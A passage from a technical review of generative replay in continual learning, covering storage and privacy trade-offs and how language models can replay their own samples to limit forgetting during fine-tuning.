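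Shen and colleagues trained detectors on six datasets in turn and measured the probability, as a percentage, that a detector rates a fake as more suspicious than a real face. Averaged over all six datasets after the last task, plain generative replay scored 91.6, the full generative method scored about 96, and SUR-LID, the best method with 500 stored samples per task, scored 94.8. The full method improves on plain generative replay by adjusting training when generated "real" faces resemble the new fakes. SUR-LID also has its own additions to plain replay, so comparing it with either generative method doesn't isolate the effect of generated samples. A direct test would use stored faces in the full method and keep everything else unchanged.

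The full generative method also scored higher on a second sequence of four datasets, 93.7 to 90.5. Under a protocol from earlier work, it averaged 89.8, about the same as two competing methods (90.0 and 89.8). Both the generative method and a method that stores real faces improved with more samples, so a larger buffer would probably narrow the difference, but it would take more storage.

Another advantage of stored real images is that they carry no traces of a generator, so they can't cause a domain shortcut. In *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut*, correcting for the shortcut brought replay from a pretrained image model to about the level of methods that store real images.

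### Storage and computing time

The 10,000 CIFAR-100 photographs stored in the 2022 comparison take about 31 MB uncompressed, at 3,072 bytes each. The methods with generators used up to three times as many weights as the other methods. The layer sizes that van de Ven and colleagues give imply that the generator for standard replay had about 13 million weights. At four bytes each, these take more than 50 MB, enough space for about 17,000 photographs, or 170 per class. Despite taking more space, the generator gave much lower accuracy on this dataset than the stored photographs did.

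Brain-inspired replay should need only about half as many extra weights, because its generator and solver share an encoder. Storing the weights at two bytes each would halve their size again, while image compression would shrink the buffer. Training also requires a frozen copy of the old generator while the new one learns.

Larger images favour the generator because stored examples take up more memory. A 256 by 256 pixel colour image takes 64 times as much space as a CIFAR photograph, so 10,000 of them would take about 2 GB uncompressed. Generators for large images have more weights too, but the number of weights does not have to rise in proportion to the number of pixels.

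Experience replay usually takes less computation than generative replay, because it has no generator to train or sample from. The robot experiment also required simulating, tracking and judging 40 episodes per task. The generative classifier avoids replay during training but needs more computation to classify each image.

### Is a generator more private than a buffer?

Rules on medical data can prohibit storing old examples in a buffer. *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* (Verma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve methods that keep no old images. On four classes of retinal scan, learned in three tasks, brain-inspired replay was the most accurate, with 62.00% compared with 90.76% for joint training. On nine classes of colon tissue, the most accurate was a method that adds separate components for each task, with 66.82% compared with 89.28%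 for joint training. A hospital that can't keep old scans could therefore lose a lot of accuracy. It is unclear how much of this loss a small buffer would recover, since the comparison included only methods without one.

Replacing the scans with a generator does not guarantee privacy. Diffusion models can reproduce some of their training images almost exactly, especially those that occur many times in the training data. A generator trained on a few examples may also copy them, as the adversarial network seemed to do with its ten stored images of each digit.

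Shen and colleagues used two face-recognition systems to check for copied identities, and these matched only 0.08% and 0.05% of generated identities to people in the training data. This is encouraging, but a low rate can still expose someone when the trainer draws many samples. If 0.05% of generated faces were recognisable, a set of 100,000 would include 50 of them. Shen and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish generated faces from stored ones, and it did no better than chance on new faces. They see this as further evidence of privacy, but exact copies of the stored faces would pass the same test.

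Stored examples and generators pose different privacy risks to patients. A buffer of 100 scans drawn from 6,000 patients reveals those scans to anyone who obtains it, but contains no images from the other patients. A generator trained on all 6,000 might reveal something about any of them, though probably about only a few. If a patient withdraws consent, the trainer can delete their scan from the buffer in seconds. Removing their influence from a generator may require retraining it without the scan, which is difficult once the original data are gone. In both cases the solver has also learned from the patients, so deleting the buffer or generator would not remove everything learned from them.

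A frozen, pretrained generator avoids training on private images, but its prompts can still contain private information. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* uses written descriptions as prompts. These are harmless for photographs of bicycles, but a detailed description of a patient's scan could be sensitive.

Privacy also conflicts with coverage of the rarest cases. If only one patient in the training data has a condition, the generator can learn what it looks like only from that patient's scans. The more accurately it reproduces those scans, the more it reveals about the patient, but if it leaves them out, replay can't stop the solver from forgetting how to recognise the condition.

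## Can a language model generate its own replay data?

Unlike a digit classifier, which needs a generator to supply its replay images, a language model learns to produce its own inputs. It trains by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and the product of these predictions is the probability of the whole text:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_t p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

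A language model defines a probability distribution over text and can generate new text by sampling from it one token at a time, so one network is both generator and solver. Samples from a frozen copy of the old model follow that model's distribution exactly, although this distribution only approximates that of the model's training text.

### Early versions

*LAMOL* (Sun, Ho and Lee, 2019) trained GPT-2 to generate its own replay data. Every task was written as a passage, a question and an answer, and the model learned both to give the answer and to generate whole examples after a special token. Before each new task, the model generated examples of old tasks, equal in number to 20% of the new task's examples. The average score on five language tasks was 73.1, compared with 51.5 for plain sequential training, 76.0 with the same amount of real replay and 76.6 for joint training. When all tasks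 share one generation token, examples of the oldest tasks become rare in the samples, as the oldest digits do with an unconditional generator. Giving each task its own token evened out the tasks' shares of the samples and raised the score to 74.3.

*Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Ke and Liu, 2022) reports that language models had difficulty generating examples for summarisation. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024) gave the generator more help by showing the original Llama-2-7b two examples before it wrote more. The latest fine-tuned model then rewrote the answers. After five tasks, the average score for overlap with reference answers was 52.2, compared with 50.3 when replaying 10% of the real data and 19.0 with no replay. The method still used 1% of the real data as demonstrations.

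### Two replay losses

Marek and colleagues dispense with demonstrations and prompts. They sample text from the frozen model and compare two ways of training on it. The next-token loss treats each token in the replay text as the correct answer. The KL penalty compares the old and new models' full sets of probabilities at each position. On text that the old model generated, the two have the same gradient on average. With $\pi$ for the old weights and $\theta$ for the new ones,

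$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,p_\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\pi}[\log p_\pi(x)]}_{\text{does not depend on }\theta} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\pi}[-\log p_\theta(x)]}_{\text{next-token loss}}$$

Training can change only the second term, which is the next-token loss on the old model's samples. The left side also equals the expected sum of the KL penalties at each position, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities.

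The two gradients are equal on average, but the next-token loss is noisier because it uses hard targets (the sampled tokens), while the KL penalty uses soft targets (the old model's probabilities). Suppose the old model gives "colour" a probability of 20% and "color" 80%, and the new model agrees. The KL penalty then has a gradient of zero. The next-token loss pushes the score for "colour" up with a gradient of size 0.8 in the one sample in five that contains it, and down with a gradient of size 0.2 in the other four. These pushes cancel over many samples, but usually not in a small batch.

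On text from another source, the two losses are lowest at different predictions. If a corpus has "colour" at that point 90% of the time, the next-token loss is lowest when the new model also gives it 90%. The KL penalty is still lowest at 20%, because its target is the old model's probability wherever the text comes from.

### Replay without prompts

Marek and colleagues first taught a model with two million parameters (trainable weights) four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Before each new task, they froze the model and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. Accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed without replay, and replay eliminated the forgetting. The samples looked exactly like the real training examples, which is much easier with short strings of digits than with prose.

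In the next test, which used prose, a model with 205 million parameters learned from 30 billion tokens of general web text and then trained repeatedly on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The model forgot least with the KL penalty, whether the replay text was real or self-generated, and only slightly more with the next-token loss. So the model's own samples could replace the original data here. With LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, the model learned less mathematics than with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more of the web text.

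Each text used to train these models began with an identifier for its corpus, to distinguish the datasets, and replay samples began with the old corpus's identifier. With one shared start token, a model that has learned both web text and mathematics has no information about which comes next. If it assigns each a probability of one half, the probability of the first word of a web text halves, which adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the loss on that word. The measured loss on web text would then rise even if the model had forgotten nothing. The task-specific tokens in LAMOL serve the same purpose as these identifiers.

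Replay also made training faster. A low learning rate, meaning small weight changes at each step, reduced forgetting in the researchers' experiments, but halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed. With replay, a small model could train at a high rate without much forgetting.

### When the replay text comes from another corpus

For their most realistic test, Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data. Chat models are also usually trained to write replies but not users' messages, so someone would have to choose the prompts, and any list of prompts could miss part of what the model has learned. The researchers instead gave the model only the token that marks the start of a text, and it generated text like its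 pretraining data, including the openings of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

They compared these samples with substitute text from the public training data of OLMo 3. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text. Replaying the OLMo text with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than training with no replay.

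Both losses used the same OLMo text, so coverage can't explain why one worked and the other did harm. Marek and colleagues suggest that the next-token loss made the model learn a new distribution in addition to Verilog, whereas the KL term only penalized changes to its predictions. With a KL penalty, the replayed text must still cover the contexts in which the model uses its old knowledge, as the density bound on the old loss requires, but it doesn't have to match the old data in style or proportions. OLMo's training data are very broad, and a corpus of recipes would probably have protected much less of that knowledge.

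Text sampled from a bare start token resembles documents rather than conversations, so replaying it may not protect behaviour that the model learned only from chat, such as declining harmful requests. The three benchmarks would not reveal such a loss.

Replaying substitute text with the next-token loss does not always do harm. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five writing tasks, one per run, with 1,000 examples each. They used LoRA and replayed one passage of open web text for each new example. They measured forgetting as the fall in average score on six general benchmarks, and gain as the rise in a similarity score on the new task.

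| Added to ordinary fine-tuning | Forgetting | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Web text with next-token loss | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| KL penalty on the new task's inputs, weight 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| KL penalty on the new task's inputs, weight 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Web text and KL penalty, weight 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Here web text cut forgetting by about two thirds. The result may be the opposite because there was much more forgetting to prevent, so any harm from learning the style of the web text was small by comparison. The models, training methods and new tasks also differed, so the two studies don't show when the next-token loss becomes harmful.

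A KL penalty on the new inputs alone removed most of the forgetting. This method is close to Learning without Forgetting, which barely helped when a network had to tell all ten digits apart. The penalty probably worked better here because the five writing tasks used ordinary English, which draws on many of a language model's general abilities. It still interfered with learning the new task, because both applied to the same text. When the penalty was weighted heavily enough to almost stop forgetting, the models lost more than a quarter of their gain on the new task.

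Riemer and colleagues also tried self-generated replay, but the samples were not diverse enough to make a meaningful difference. A language model can represent a broad distribution and still produce narrow samples, depending on the prompt and how much randomness is used in sampling.

### Recovering the instructions behind a chat model

*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ding and Wang, 2025) samples users' messages too. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, Llama-3-70B-Instruct continued with a plausible request, and Ding and Wang collected 100,000 requests this way. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote three answers to every request. The same three models then scored all nine answers, and the highest-scoring answer was kept.

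They then trained Llama on a mix of 17% medical questions and 83% replay, and compared their replay data with eight public instruction datasets used in the same proportion. The table shows some of the results. The average is over four general benchmarks.

| Replay data | Competition mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None: Llama before medical training | 23.34 | 39.00 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 (public) | 15.62 | 37.09 |
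| Evol-Instruct (best public set) | 22.30 | 38.81 |
| Llama's requests, one answer each from Llama | 23.11 | 38.81 |
| Llama's requests, best of three from Llama | 23.06 | 39.06 |
| Llama's requests, best of nine from three models | 23.29 | 39.21 |

The largest losses with public data were in mathematics. Ding and Wang found that Llama's own requests included a substantial share of mathematics, coding and reasoning, and argue that many public datasets contain too little of these. That fits the coverage argument, but the datasets also differ in answer quality. Only the two versions in which Llama wrote all the answers count as purely self-generated replay, because GPT-4's answers could also have taught Llama something new. Even the simplest version matched the best public dataset on average. The comparison does not include a model trained on the medical data alone, so it ranks the replay datasets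 but does not show how much forgetting each prevented.

### Can replay protect tasks that nobody listed?

A trainer can ask the model for examples of abilities known to matter, but a list of those abilities will never be complete. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, tested whether replaying listed tasks also protects unlisted ones. Their list, or "task bank", contained four benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). A frozen copy of the model wrote new questions and answers for each. The researchers then measured performance on four other benchmarks that were not used in the replay.

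The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after Qwen3-4B learned C-STANCE, a task of recognising the stance a text takes. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| | No replay | Replay of one task | Real replay, four tasks | Generated replay, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE (new task) | +27.77 | +27.74 | +27.86 | +27.85 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | −6.10 | −6.70 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
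| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | −5.54 | −4.04 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| PIQA (everyday physical problems) | −3.99 | −3.49 | +0.51 | +0.66 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | −1.73 | −1.73 | +2.47 | +3.07 |
| Average of the four unlisted tasks | −4.34 | −3.99 | +0.86 | +1.07 |

Replaying one task barely protected the unlisted tasks, while replaying four protected them completely on average. Generated examples worked about as well as real ones, with too small a difference to favour either. Replay did not reduce the gain on the new task.

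However, the unlisted tasks were fairly close to the listed ones. SVAMP resembles GSM8K, ARC-Challenge resembles the science questions in MMLU, and HellaSwag requires common sense similar to what PIQA tests. The experiment shows that protection extends to related tasks, but it gives little evidence about abilities unlike anything on the list, such as translating Welsh or writing a sonnet.

Average accuracy can also hide forgetting. In one set of experiments with Qwen3-4B, the model lost the correct answer on 3.56% of questions and gained it on 3.61%, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. Cho and colleagues therefore also measure retention, the share of initially correct answers that are still correct after training.

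They used retention to test whether a bank covering more benchmarks protects better against forgetting. One bank held MMLU and GSM8K, another held HellaSwag and BoolQ, and a third held all four. The new task was MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Model | Retention on unlisted tasks, combined bank | Advantage over the better half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 88.70% | 4.42 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.28% | 3.32 points |
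| Qwen3-4B | 96.01% | 2.99 points |

The combined bank had the best average at every size, though not the best score on every unlisted task. Its gain on MedQA was 0.28 to 0.60 points smaller than the gain without replay.

The largest model could also help choose what to replay. When it saw the new task and picked two of the four listed tasks, retention was 95.69%, compared with 92.94% for a random pair. This was 0.32 points below retention with the full bank. The two smaller models chose no better than chance. In a single run, Qwen3-1.7B also proposed tasks of its own. Accuracy fell by 4.49 points on MedQA itself and by an average of almost 18 points on the unlisted tasks. Much of that average drop came from SVAMP, where the model often stopped giving its answer as a readable number. There was no comparison run without the proposed tasks, so it is unclear whether they caused the drops.

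In these experiments, replay examples were added to the new ones. Another experiment fixed the total at 256 examples, 59 of which were replay. Generated replay reduced the loss on the worst-affected unlisted task from 1.56 to 0.68 points, but the gain on MedQA fell from 1.17 to 0.49. With real replay, the loss was 0.88 and the gain 0.98. These are averages of only two runs, and in the generated version the model wrote only the answers, to questions taken from real data. Some of the apparent protection may also come from training less on the new task.

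### Replaying a little about many facts

Breadth matters for individual facts too. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, analyse a Transformer (the standard language-model design) with a single layer. In this model, each token in a sentence, such as a person's first name, votes for possible answers according to how often they have appeared together. If a share $\alpha$ of the training data is new, training moves these votes towards

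$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{old frequencies} + \alpha\times\text{new frequencies}$$

Suppose the name "John" went with mathematics in the old data and goes with physics in the new data. Without replay, the model ends up associating "John" only with physics. With 10% replay, a tenth of the association stays with mathematics, which may be enough for the model to answer "mathematics" when the rest of the full name is also associated with it.

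In this theory, penalties on weight changes, such as elastic weight consolidation, only slow forgetting, while replay changes the weights training converges to. This conclusion depends on some weights having almost no measured importance, so that the penalty barely constrains them. If the penalty on every relevant weight is non-negligible, it changes the end point too, as in the earlier one-weight example, where the penalised weight stopped at $1/(1+s)$. In the experiments, elastic weight consolidation slowed the early forgetting but left the final result unchanged.

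The researchers tested replay on invented biographies of 120,000 people, a sixth of whom appeared only in the new data. One replay set contained one biography of every old person, and another of the same size contained two biographies each for half of them. The model forgot noticeably less with the set that covered everyone, since replaying one person's birthday does little to help it remember anyone else's. Even 10% replay preserved a substantial amount of the old knowledge.

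Generated replay also has to cover those facts. When the model generated half of the training data, a version of LAMOL reached 21% accuracy on the first token of facts about the old people, and prompting with random snippets of the new data reached 19%. Wang and colleagues instead chose the snippets that received the most attention from the model, reasoning that these carry the most specific information, and accuracy rose to 56%. All three versions learned the new facts about equally well. They also used the same old model and the same amount of replay, so the prompts determined how much of the model's knowledge the samples recovered.

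### When the model has no room left

Good replay can't prevent forgetting if the model can't hold both the old and the new knowledge. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits per parameter. A model with six million parameters could therefore hold at most three megabytes. They trained one model of this size on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter, and another on 20 tokens per parameter. They then taught both models Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text.

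The lightly trained model learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. In a wider set of runs, a weak penalty let every model learn Spanish but made its English much worse, while a strong penalty preserved English but kept small or heavily trained models from reaching the target in Spanish.

A lightly trained model also has less English to lose, which could explain part of the difference. To rule this out, the researchers compared models of different sizes that had reached the same loss on English, and the larger ones forgot less. Adding replay reduced forgetting more than adding parameters did. The limit matters most for small models meant to run cheaply, since developers train some of them on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. But most models in these experiments had no more than 46 million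 parameters, and the researchers inferred spare capacity from size and loss without measuring it.

Spare capacity alone does not prevent forgetting. In Riemer and colleagues' experiments without replay or a penalty, larger Qwen2.5 models forgot more than smaller ones. The smallest model lost 9.3 points, while the 14-billion-parameter model lost 20.9 and ended slightly below the smallest model's original score.

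### Larger models and the share of replay

When the original data are available, trainers often replay a large share of them. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) tested shares of 25% and 50% on models that learned English, then French, then German. For a model with a billion parameters, the final loss on English was 3.70 without replay, 2.78 with 25% and 2.50 with 50%. But replay raised the loss on German, the newest language, from 2.00 to 2.22 with 25% and 2.33 with 50%.

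How much replay helps depends on the new data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on data far from the pretraining text, such as formal mathematics problems, causes more forgetting and benefits most from replay. Replay can also improve performance on the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that mixing general web text into fine-tuning reduced the target data needed by a factor of up to 1.87 in 150-million-parameter models. In eight-billion-parameter models, replay raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Both studies used real pretraining data, so they don't show that self-generated text would bring the same benefit.

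Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, used self-generated replay to adapt a much larger model, NVIDIA's open 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, to Welsh, British culture and computer terminal work. Drayson reports that 22% of the training examples were typical of the original model. The three replay datasets add up to that share, but 15,000 of their roughly 25,000 examples came from NVIDIA's published training data, so the model's own samples made up only about 9% of the mix.

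The adapted model improved from 43.6% to 52.7% on terminal tasks and from 54% to 72% on a Welsh test with only 50 questions. Its score on school mathematics barely changed, from 93.6% to 94.0%. There was no 120-billion-parameter run without replay, so it's unclear how much of this stability came from replay, or from the self-generated part of the replay data.

Drayson compared training mixes with and without generated replay on a four-billion-parameter version of Nemotron. Without replay, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 86.1% on instruction following and from 85.8% to 81.7% on school mathematics. Adding replay brought instruction following back to 88.2% but left mathematics at 81.1%. The replay prompts came from chat and instruction-following data, so they covered the ability that recovered but not mathematics. Other training settings also changed between these runs, so the result is suggestive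 but not a controlled test.
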